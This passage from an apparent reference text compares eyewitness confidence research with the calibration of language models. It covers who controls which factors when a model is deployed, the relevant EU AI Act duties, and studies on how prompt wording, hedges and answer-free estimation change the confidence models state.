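The positions of the criteria, which are estimated from all the answers, provide a separate test of the account. When Semmler and colleagues let the criteria vary freely, they got 1.40, 1.86 and 2.36 for the short distance and 1.39, 2.06 and 2.79 for the long one, very close to what the formula gives. Forcing the likelihood ratios to be equal at both distances made almost no difference to the model's fit (p = .999), though Semmler and colleagues say that such a close match is probably a coincidence. Forcing the criteria to stay at the same signal strengths made the fit only marginally worse (p = .052). The data therefore favour the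 idea that people adjusted their criteria, but don't firmly rule out that they didn't.

### Other conditions, and real robberies

Semmler and colleagues also reproduce the results of earlier experiments on estimator variables other than distance. These experiments compared short and long delays before the lineup, viewing times of 5 and 90 seconds, full and divided attention, culprits with and without a weapon, and culprits of the same race as the witness or a different one. None of these factors appreciably affected the PPV of high-confidence identifications, although some lowered it at lower levels of confidence. Where that happens, the gap in accuracy between confident and unconfident witnesses grows, so confidence becomes more informative under bad conditions, contrary to the optimality hypothesis.

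The same pattern seems to hold outside the laboratory. In 2013, the Houston police's robbery division showed witnesses 348 six-person photo lineups, run by officers who did not know which photograph showed the suspect. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses. The researchers did not record viewing conditions, but a survey of the same division's cases from the previous year suggests that they were poor. Robbers and witnesses were of different races in 61.6% of those cases, 73.5% involved a weapon, and the average delay before the identification procedure was more than a month. Even so, the estimated accuracy of high-confidence identifications in the 2013 lineups was very high and similar to that in laboratory studies.

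The Houston accuracy figures are estimates, since nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty. The study also had no comparison group of witnesses who had seen robbers under good conditions. It is good evidence that confident witnesses can be accurate after ordinary robberies, but weaker evidence that viewing conditions make no difference.

### When bad conditions do break the link

Some of the contrary evidence comes from the distance experiment itself. Among people who took the lineup test on the spot, either while still facing the place where the person had stood or just after turning away, the PPV of high-confidence identifications fell from 98% at the short distance to 90% at the long one, a fivefold increase in the share of mistakes. The model fit these answers badly, and requiring constant likelihood ratios made the fit much worse. Semmler and colleagues suggest that these people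 were trying to hold a fresh image in mind instead of retrieving a memory, but say the reason for the difference is unclear. They consider the on-the-spot test less relevant to real cases. That may be true for photo lineups, but police sometimes show a witness a single suspect within minutes of the crime.

In a 2014 experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, participants looked at eight people from 5 to 37 metres away and then judged 16 photographs one by one. The accuracy of their high-confidence answers seems to have dropped sharply with distance, though Lampinen and colleagues did not analyse this. Semmler and colleagues point out the drop, but doubt that a test with many faces is a good guide to the behaviour of a witness who sees one culprit and one lineup.

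*The Effect of Viewing Distance on Empirical Discriminability and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship* (Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues, 2020) reports a test that avoids this objection. In the second experiment, 3,762 people from across the United States each watched one video of a man stealing a woman's purse, filmed from 3, 10 or 20 metres away. After a three-minute nature film, they saw a fair lineup of six photographs. When the thief was in the lineup, 54% picked him at 3 metres, 30% at 10 metres and 19% at 20 metres. When he was absent, 41% picked somebody at 3 metres, 60% at 10 metres and 72% at 20 metres.

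High-confidence identifications were highly accurate when witnesses saw the theft from 3 or 10 metres, but not from 20. At 20 metres, witnesses who claimed 90–100% confidence were not measurably more accurate than those who claimed less than 60%. In an earlier experiment with 438 students, confident identifications were not highly accurate at 10 metres either, but there were too few of them for Lockamyeir and colleagues to be sure. People in that experiment who saw the thief from 10 or 20 metres mostly gave confidence ratings of 50% or less, so they knew to some extent that their memories were poor.

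That might not be enough, because the formula's ln(L)/d' term becomes enormous as d' gets close to zero. With a d' of 0.5, a witness who wanted a likelihood ratio of 13.34 before claiming high confidence would need a signal 5.4 standard deviations above the average for innocent faces. The culprit's face would produce a signal that strong less than once in a million times. On the constant-likelihood-ratio account, confident identifications should therefore practically disappear when memory is very weak, but people do not seem to adjust that much. Stretch and Wixted, who tested memory for lists of items in 1998, found that criteria spread apart when memory was weaker, but not as much as they should. A small shortfall would do little harm when d' falls from 1.73 to 1.20, but much more when it falls close to zero.

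This could also reconcile the two distance experiments, since distance matters only through its effect on memory. Lindsay's participants looked straight at a person standing still, while Lockamyeir's watched a small video without knowing whom they would have to recognise. At 20 metres, only 19% of Lockamyeir's participants later picked the thief, half the share of Lindsay's participants who picked the right person seen from 20 to 50 metres.

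Researchers have not found the point at which high confidence stops being a useful sign of accuracy, if there is a single one. According to NYU Shanghai, Pekka Santtila and his colleagues studied some 1,500 people and found that identifications from more than 40 metres were highly unreliable, and those from more than 100 metres were no better than a guess. Lockamyeir and colleagues report that high confidence still indicated high accuracy in that study at distances of 5 to 40 metres. But that result pools eight distances, so good results at 5 metres could have hidden bad ones at 40, and beyond 40 metres too few people were highly confident to analyse. *The masked villain* (2023) combined distance with poor lighting and masks. In some of these combinations, people picked the culprit no more often than chance, though across the whole experiment high confidence still indicated accuracy.

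Real crimes often combine several bad conditions. In *Estimator variables can matter even for high-confidence lineup identifications*, Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) tested 2,191 students, some under a combination of conditions that produces very good memory and others under one that produces very poor memory. The second group made significantly fewer high-confidence identifications of the suspect, as Semmler and colleagues would expect. But Giacona and colleagues add that the differences are substantial if few of the suspects in lineups are guilty.

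The distance data show how the base rate can have this effect. When half of the lineups contain the culprit, the PPV is 97% for the short distance and 95% for the long one. With the same hit rates and false alarm rates, the PPVs fall to 79% and 68% when only one lineup in ten contains the culprit, so the gap grows from two percentage points to 11. Most experiments use equal base rates, which can make a real difference in evidential strength look negligible.

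Some estimator variables don't weaken a witness's memory. A man may have shaved off his beard or started to wear glasses since the crime, so a witness may remember his face very well and still have trouble recognizing his photograph. *Natural Appearance Change Dramatically Harms Eyewitness Identification Accuracy* (2026) reports three experiments on such changes, two of which also included changes that come with the passage of time. In all three, a changed appearance reduced correct identifications and discriminability and weakened the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Learning from everyday mistakes might not help here, because a witness has no way of knowing that the robber has changed his hair, whereas she usually knows that she saw him from far away.

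### What police procedures do

The police can weaken the link even when the witness had a good view. Wixted and Wells therefore limit their claim that high-confidence identifications are "remarkably accurate" to adults taking a first, uncontaminated memory test under good procedures. The lineup must be fair, the officer must not influence the witness, and the witness must state her confidence immediately. Lockamyeir and colleagues add that the witness should see only one lineup.

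Fairness matters so much because most mistaken witnesses in a fair lineup pick a filler. In Lindsay's delayed test, eight people who had seen the person from the long distance picked a face with high confidence, and three of them were wrong. The PPV is still 95% rather than 5/8 because it counts only identifications of a suspect, and only one face in six is the suspect's. In a lineup where the suspect stands out, mistaken witnesses will tend to pick him. If they all did, the false alarm rate at high confidence would be 2/107 instead of a sixth of that, and the PPV would fall from 95% to about 76%. At the short distance it would fall from 97% to 85%. The witnesses' memories and confidence would be the same, but a witness with a good view in the unfair lineup would deserve less trust than one with a poor view in the fair lineup.

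Lineup instructions can also weaken this link. Officers sometimes warn a witness that the culprit may no longer look the way he did at the time of the crime. *The Ability to Infer Witness Accuracy From High-Confidence Lineup Identifications Is Undermined* (Charman, Shambaugh and Cahill, 2022) reports that both this warning and an actual change in appearance make high confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Police can stop giving the warning, but they cannot control whether the culprit's appearance changes.

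Even an officer who doesn't know which face is the suspect's can influence a witness. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* describes experiments in which witnesses were told that the lineup administrator did not know who the suspect was. During a lineup without the culprit, the administrator made seemingly spontaneous remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2". Such a remark isn't evidence of guilt, but an unsure witness may treat it as a reason to choose.

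Feedback after an identification can raise a witness's confidence but can't change whether the identification was accurate. In 1998 Wells and Bradfield showed people a lineup without the culprit, so everyone who picked a face was wrong. Those who were told they had picked the suspect later reported being more certain than those who were told nothing. In Lindsay's data, if an officer had congratulated everyone who picked the suspect and all of them had become highly confident as a result, the high-confidence identifications would have included all the hesitant ones. Their PPV would then have fallen to the overall PPV, from 97% to 89% at the short distance and from 95% to 83% at the long one. The National Academies cite two later meta-analyses of the feedback effect, by Douglass and Steblay in 2006 and by Steblay, Wells and Douglass in 2014, but caution that none of the quantitative reviews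 they examined, on any eyewitness topic, met all current standards for such work.

Wells and Bradfield found that witnesses who were told they were right became more confident and also remembered having had a better view of the culprit. A careless remark by an officer can therefore also distort the account a court uses to allow for bad viewing conditions.

### How far the contrast holds

Estimator variables can break the link between confidence and accuracy even when the lineup is run well. When a witness identifies a suspect with high confidence from a first, fair lineup, and that confidence is recorded at once, the PPV of the identification has held up well across differences in delay, viewing time, attention, weapons and race, and across moderate differences in distance. It has not held up when the witness saw a video of the crime from 20 metres away or when the culprit's appearance had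 changed. At lower levels of confidence, poor conditions fairly often make identifications less trustworthy.

Some system variables weaken the link between confidence and accuracy more than others. The police partly control how long a witness waits for the lineup, but a longer wait mostly weakens her memory, and in the experiments on delay her high confidence remained a good guide to accuracy. An unfair lineup favours one face, and an officer's praise adds confidence that did not come from memory, so either can make high confidence a worse guide.

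Smalarz's 2021 classification separates these cases better. Kulak, a graduate student at Arizona State University, explains in a thesis that it distinguishes general impairment variables, which make eyewitness memory worse overall, from suspect-bias variables, which can explain why a witness picked the suspect even if he is innocent. Either kind may be within or outside the justice system's control. Darkness is a general impairment variable that the police cannot change. An officer who knows who the suspect is and hints at him creates a suspect bias that the police could have prevented. But if a neighbour sends the witness a photograph of the man everyone on the street suspects, she may later recognise his face from the photograph rather than the crime, and be very confident even if the police have done everything right.

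## Who controls what when a language model is deployed

Wells based his distinction on what a single body, the justice system, can control. A language model's answer depends on choices by at least the developer, the deployer and the user. In the library example, the library cannot change what the model learned about engineering prizes, and the developer does not know that a visitor is about to ask about one. Applying Wells's distinction to language models therefore requires specifying each time which party's control is meant.

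### A definition with an actor and a deadline

For a single answer from a model, a factor is anything that can change whether the answer is right or how much confidence the model states in it. A factor is a system variable for an actor who can set it before the model produces the answer, and an estimator variable for one who cannot. The definition includes factors that change only the stated confidence because an officer's praise can change a witness's confidence without changing whether the witness is right, and the police can forbid praise.

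Setting a factor means choosing its value. If an actor controls only part of a factor, it helps to split the factor, as with the delay before a lineup. For example, the length of a conversation can be split into the number of messages the user sends and the number of earlier messages the deployer passes to the model with each new one.

The deadline matters because a model often states its confidence after it has answered. If it does so in a separate turn, that statement counts as its own answer with a later deadline, and anything that happens between the two can affect it. The stated confidence is still a reflector variable. If a deployer instructs the model to say "95%" every time, the number no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be correct.

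This mapping is a proposal. A brief literature search found no published paper that applies Wells's terms to language models, though it may have missed some. Some papers come close. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) cites research on how witnesses put their confidence into words. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a method from the study of human memory, reports that feedback reversed the link between models' confidence and their accuracy.

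The table applies the definition to a typical product, in which the deployer uses the model through the developer's paid online service. Training rewards are scores used during training to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each token is.

| Factor | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sets | Cannot set | Cannot set |
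| Training rewards | Sets | Cannot set | Cannot set |
| Choice of model | Decides which models to offer and withdraw | Sets, from those on offer | Sometimes, from a menu |
| System instructions | Cannot set | Sets | Cannot set |
| Sampling settings | Fixes them for some models | Sets them for the others | Cannot set |
| Search tools | Decides which models support them | Sets | Sometimes, with a switch |
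| Conversation length | Sets the maximum | Can shorten what the model receives | Sets the number of messages |
| Stored memory | Cannot set | Sets what the product keeps | Sometimes can delete it |
| Wording of the confidence question | Cannot set | Sets | Can ask in their own words |
| Difficulty of the question | Partly, through training | Partly, by having the model ask for details | Partly, by choosing and wording the question |
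| User's objections | Cannot set | Cannot set, but can ask for confidence first | Sets |

Other arrangements change the entries. A library that runs an open model on its own computers can choose the sampling settings and train the model further. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both developer and deployer, so nearly everything except the user's behaviour is a system variable for it.

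For some models, control over sampling settings has moved from deployers to developers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, deployers have to remove the settings for randomness, and any request for token probabilities, whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers. Deployers can't turn reasoning off in two of these models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes a similar limit for Claude Opus 5, which returns an error if a request sets the randomness to anything but the default. Deployers can still choose how much effort Astra, Sol and Opus 5 spend on reasoning.

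This also affects which confidence signals a deployer can use. Without token probabilities, a library that uses GPT-6 Astra cannot compute the length-corrected likelihood or P(True). It can still ask the model how confident it is, or measure agreement among repeated answers.

### Hard cases

Search is difficult to classify because it makes up for a gap in the model's knowledge without closing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. If a visitor asks who won a prize in June 2026, the model cannot have learned the answer in training. With a search tool, it may find a page that names the winner, and the page's text becomes part of its context. If the library switches the tool off, the next visitor who asks will get a guess. For the library, what the model learned is therefore an estimator variable, and whether it can search is a system variable.

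Giving a language model a search tool has no good equivalent in police work, because showing a witness the suspect's photograph before the lineup would contaminate her memory. A user generally wants the right answer and does not care whether it came from the model's training or from a web page. But with search, the model's stated confidence depends largely on the page, which may be wrong. A library that adds search therefore replaces one estimator variable with another, unless it limits the tool to sources it has checked, such as its own catalogue.

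A user's objection can affect only the confidence that a model states after it. Suppose the model answers "Sugeno, 90%" and the visitor replies that he is sure it was someone else. The library cannot prevent this reply, so the objection is an estimator variable for any confidence the model states afterwards. The library can ask for a percentage with every answer and keep that first figure on the screen, much as the officer asks the cashier how sure she is before anyone can comment on her choice. If the library wants a second opinion later, it can send the original question again without the objection.

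The library may lose useful corrections by doing this. An officer who says "good, that's our man" usually knows nothing about what the witness saw, whereas a visitor who objects may have the programme of the award ceremony in front of him. A model that ignores all objections would ignore his too. The deployer can control whether the model first states its confidence before the objection, but cannot know in advance which objections are correct.

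Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish questions that are hard because they leave out information from questions that are complete but still hard. In one of their tests, a model has to name a city from clues, such as that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. Several cities fit, and no amount of knowledge would tell the model which one the questioner means. In another test, the first clues already determine a single answer, but they are obscure. A user can fix the first kind of question by adding a detail, but someone has to supply knowledge or a better hint to make the second kind easier.

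Users often ask incomplete questions. *Position*, a paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) on the uncertainty of language-model agents, cites a 2020 finding by Min and colleagues that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, are ambiguous. It gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not say in which country. A model can ask for the missing detail, but in tests the paper describes, the best model, an old version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models have changed a great deal since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and suggests instructions for deployers who would rather it made reasonable assumptions. Whether the model asks is therefore partly a system variable for the deployer,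 though the user still decides whether to reply.

A developer's update can change factors that looked fixed. A request that does not mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also tells deployers to remove instructions such as "check your work", because Opus 5 checks its work anyway and the instruction makes it check too much. If a library had tuned its instructions to Opus 4.8, the same words would have a different effect after the update, and any figures on the accuracy of answers given with 90% confidence would describe a model the library no longer used.

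A deployer that has chosen a particular version gets such changes only when it switches to another. But the developer decides how long the old version remains available. For example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two models, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, on 10 August 2026. Any deployer still using them had to switch by then, whether or not it had tested a replacement. A witness's memory also changes, but mostly by fading rather than by scheduled replacement.

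### Chance, lack of knowledge and control

Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the world, such as the result of a fair die, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not having learned who won the Rosenblatt Award, and is usually described as reducible. These two kinds do not correspond to estimator and system variables. A gap in the training data, as in the award example, is epistemic and reducible, but a deployer who has no search tool cannot do anything about it, so for that deployer it is an estimator variable.

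Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that the two terms have no agreed meaning. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both equally likely. A common formula splits the total uncertainty about the next toss like this:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty if one knew the coin + disagreement between the possible coins

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. The total is 1 bit, the uncertainty of an even bet. If the learner knew which coin it was, the uncertainty would be zero, so the whole bit is epistemic, which is the highest possible value. But other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many possibilities remain. By that measure it is close to its minimum, because the learner has ruled out all but two coins.

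A learner who knows nothing about the coin considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the average uncertainty given the coin's bias is about 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits for disagreement. By the first definition, this learner has much less epistemic uncertainty than the one who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities. By the second, it has the maximum. A third group of researchers measures how far a question is from the training data, and their approach can't settle the comparison without more details.

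The word "irreducible" has a similar problem. If an analyst fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data she collects. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it. Others call it reducible because she could fit a curve instead. They disagree about what the analyst may change. The definition of a system variable makes this explicit by specifying whether the actor is the developer, who can choose a different kind of model, or the library, which cannot.

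Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the cases came out in much the same order on both. Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms are useful for some purposes, such as choosing which examples to add to a model's training data, provided that researchers define them each time.

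The labels "reducible" and "irreducible" are even less stable in conversations. If a user asks for a film's release date without saying which country he means, the uncertainty is irreducible for a model that has to answer now, but reducible for a model that can ask him. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that modellers use the labels only to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. This is the closest existing idea to the system/estimator split, because it makes the label depend on a person.

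Suppose a library could add a search tool but decides not to pay for one. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account allows the library to call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, because it has no plan to reduce that uncertainty. The search tool is still a system variable under the definition proposed here, because the library is able to add it. This matters for responsibility, since Wells's case for studying system variables rested on the errors that the justice system could prevent, whether or not it wanted to.

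Some factors on the list can change the model's stated confidence without changing the uncertainty about the answer. If the library changes "How sure are you?" to "What is the probability that this is wrong?", the stated number may change even though the world and the model's knowledge stay the same. Dividing uncertainty only into aleatoric and epistemic leaves out this factor, but it may matter as much as the others to a user who has only the stated confidence to judge by.

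### Two ways in which a model is unlike a witness

A deployer can put the same question to fresh copies of a model as often as it likes, because a copy that starts with the same context and no stored memory has no trace of earlier attempts. The library can therefore ask about the award 20 times with each of two wordings of the confidence question and attribute any consistent difference to the wording. The police should test a witness only once, because seeing a face in the first lineup makes it more familiar in the second. Psychologists studying how an instruction affects witnesses have to compare groups of different people, so they never learn what the same cashier would have said under a different instruction.

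Twenty copies of a model provide less evidence than 20 independent witnesses. In the example from Semmler and colleagues, an identification multiplied the odds of guilt by three. If two such witnesses saw the robber separately and independently picked the same man, the odds would rise from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Two copies of a model share the same training, so if one has learned a wrong name for the award, the other probably has too. If they always agree, the second answer adds no evidence. Repeating a question can reveal that a model's answers vary, but a mistake it makes every time will look like certainty.

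The second difference is that deployers can measure a model's limits before anyone relies on it. The police could not have tested the cashier's memory for faces on a thousand robberies before the real one, so afterwards they have to apply averages from other people to her. A library can collect old reference questions with known answers, give them to the model and count how many of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In Wells's terms, the model's knowledge is still an estimator variable for the library, but the library can estimate it in advance for the specific model it uses.

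Such a test has limits. If the model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 80 of them are right, its true accuracy at that confidence could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The old questions have to resemble what visitors will ask, and the library has to repeat the test whenever it changes models. The test also shows only how often the model is wrong, not which new answers are wrong. The library may find that the model does badly on obscure prizes but have no automatic way to tell whether a new question is about one.

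### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

European law already divides responsibility among the companies behind an AI product, although its terms differ from those used here. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that builds a system on a model is a "downstream provider", whether or not it made the model.

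A library that builds an assistant on a purchased model would therefore probably be both a provider and a deployer under the Act, while one that bought a finished assistant would be only a deployer. The visitor, asking out of curiosity, is neither. In this reference, "deployer" still means the organisation that builds the product.

The Act comes closest to Wells's distinction in Article 13. Providers of high-risk AI systems must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. This amounts to a duty to list estimator variables. Where applicable, the instructions must also help deployers interpret the system's output. That could include explaining how far to trust the system's stated confidence, though the article does not mention confidence.

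This duty does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, which the EU postponed through an amending law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A library's reference assistant would probably fall outside it.

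Developers of general-purpose models have had a broader but vaguer duty since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, they must give the firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the maximum size of the input and information on the training data, but no measurements of accuracy or calibration. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

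Roles can also change with use. If a company starts screening job applicants with a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under *Article 25*. The original provider must then inform the company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

*Article 26* requires a deployer to ensure that the input data for a high-risk system are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them. A company that screens job applicants with a chatbot can choose which job descriptions and personnel records the chatbot receives, but not what the applicants write in their letters.

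## How the way of asking changes a model's stated confidence

The library from the earlier example cannot change what its model knows about engineering prizes, but it writes the sentence that asks for a percentage. That sentence corresponds to the lineup instruction in Cutler and colleagues' experiment, where the wording strongly affected how many students picked someone when the robber was absent.

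If the model has already answered, a question about its confidence can change only the confidence it states. If the user asks for an answer and a confidence percentage in one instruction, the wording may also change the answer.

### Numbers, labels and bets

Ghosh and colleagues asked their five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) for confidence in three formats. One asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The third was a bet in which the model could answer or pass. It gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and got nothing for passing.

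If a model has a stable degree of confidence, its answers should rank in much the same order in all three formats. Before running the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for each pair of formats. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and bets, and −0.069 between numbers and bets.

The models' bets often contradicted their stated confidence. If a model's confidence that it is right is p, its expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p) points, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.7 points, so the model should answer. Of the 15,000 confidence numbers the models gave, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when offered the bet. Either the number did not reflect the model's confidence or the model misinterpreted the scoring,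 which is possible with models this small.

Unlike a number or a label, a bet can also change the accuracy of the answers users receive, because the model withholds some of them, much as a witness can reject a lineup.

### Rewording the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction to answer separately from the request for confidence. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. Each model answered first and was then asked for its confidence.

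The instruction to answer had ten versions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and the request for confidence had seven. Three of the seven asked for a probability, each on a different scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), and two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The other two had the model choose from 13 phrases between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain", shown as a plain list or as lettered options.

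Xia and colleagues measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the stated confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) across versions of the prompt. Robustness was 0.986 when they reworded the instruction to answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. The average standard deviation was therefore 1.4 percentage points in the first case and 8.7 in the second, about six times as large. A standard deviation of 8.7 points would result, roughly, if four of the seven wordings of the request produced 95% and the other three 77%.

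Some of this spread may come from the conversion of phrases into numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost Certain" as 95%, so a model that states 100% as a number and then picks that phrase appears to lose five points of confidence. But the models also ranked their answers by confidence less consistently when the request switched from numbers to phrases than when it changed the scale or the noun. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones, especially with the lettered options.

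The averages also hide some large swings. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers under all ten versions of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 100% under five versions and 0% under the other five.

Rewording the request for confidence could not affect accuracy, because the model had already answered, but rewording the instruction to answer sometimes changed the answer. On PopQA, which includes questions about little-known subjects, only 64% of the versions produced the same answer as the default instruction, compared with 88% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The robustness score of 0.986 covers only the versions that produced the same answer.

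Stated confidence hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The difference was 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.23 for P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true. Robustness to rewording is therefore weak evidence by itself that a confidence measure is good, since a model that always states 95% would be perfectly robust.

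Larger and newer models seem to give more consistent confidence scores when the wording changes only slightly. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 100 factual questions using two wordings. One asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score on the same scale. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

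With 100 questions, a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value between about 0.78 and 0.90. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the two wordings produced the same level of confidence. If one wording had produced scores exactly 20 points lower on every question, the correlation would have been 1. Kale does not report whether accuracy differed between the two wordings.

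### Hedges in the answer itself

A witness who says "I think it's #4" expresses her confidence as part of the identification. Models do the same with hedges such as "probably" or "it is likely that". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether these words track a model's internal confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

The researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. To measure a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged this share over all the sentences that contained it. This method does not assume that models use hedges as people do. "Perhaps" would still be informative if a model consistently used it when 90% sure.

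Within one set of questions, the hedges were fairly consistent. The average internal confidence for each hedge predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the averages from one set of questions to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. A deployer who had worked out the average confidence behind GPT-5's "probably" in trivia answers could therefore badly misjudge its confidence if users started asking about medicine.

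For most of the models, the same hedge also went with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. The correlation was 0.63 for GPT-5 but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same phrase from a single model can reflect different levels of confidence on easy and hard subjects, much as Greenspan and colleagues' two witnesses both said "pretty confident" but meant different things by it.

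Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but much of this agreement came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the options. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore a better clue to its internal confidence than which hedge it chooses. The test did not vary the way of asking, so it cannot show whether hedging affects accuracy.

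### Asking before the answer

An officer can ask a witness how sure she is after she has chosen, or ask her beforehand whether she thinks she would recognise the robber. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with language models, asking them how likely they were to get a question right before they answered it. They call this answer-free confidence estimation. They tested it on Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced.

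The method uses two separate prompts. One shows the model ten multiple-choice questions and asks it to estimate how many it can answer correctly, without answering them. The other asks it to answer the same questions. If the model estimates seven and gets five right, it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues compared this with several other methods on questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert levels. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points and the accuracy, each averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

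| How the model gave its confidence | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its answer to a single question | ECE 27.0, accuracy 60% | ECE 33.2, accuracy 55% | ECE 23.2, accuracy 68% |
| As probabilities for several guesses | ECE 17.2, accuracy 59% | ECE 16.3, accuracy 52% | ECE 21.7, accuracy 65% |
| As an estimated score after answering ten questions | ECE 24.7, accuracy 60% | ECE 38.7, accuracy 55% | ECE 17.9, accuracy 68% |
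| As an estimated score without answering | ECE 14.5, accuracy 59% | ECE 13.8, accuracy 55% | ECE 13.2, accuracy 69% |

Answer-free estimation cut the ECE by 46% for Llama, 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o, compared with the usual method of asking for an answer and a confidence together. (Xu and colleagues attribute the 58% to GPT-4o in their text, but their results for the separate subjects show that they swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude.) Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the usual method's. Asking for several guesses also reduced the ECE, but it seems to have lowered accuracy by three to four points for Claude and GPT-4o.

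The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the model judges ten questions at a time in both, and the only difference is whether it also answers them. The ECE was lower without answering for all three models, by almost two thirds for Claude. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so that it defaults to a habitual level of confidence, but they say the mechanism remains unclear.

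The gains came from hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, Claude's ECE fell from 51.8 to 21.7. On college biology, where it got nearly 90% right, its ECE rose from 4.2 to 17.1 because its confidence was now too low. GPT-4o also became underconfident on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. When it gave its confidence with each answer, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. With answer-free estimation, it averaged 25% confidence and got 36% right.

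This pattern is partly what one would expect if the method simply lowered the model's confidence everywhere, which helps where the model is overconfident and hurts where it is not. The method seems to have done more than that for GPT-4o, whose estimates followed question difficulty more closely than they did with the other methods. Llama's and Claude's estimates stayed relatively flat.

A confidence estimate that covers ten questions is of limited help to a user with one answer. Even an estimate for a single question, made before the answer, could only separate easy questions from hard ones. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with its own difficulty and ten answers that are right or wrong by chance. An estimator that knew the difficulty of each question but ignored the answers had almost no calibration error (0.01) and an area under the ROC curve of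 0.83. But it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

### Giving the model a role

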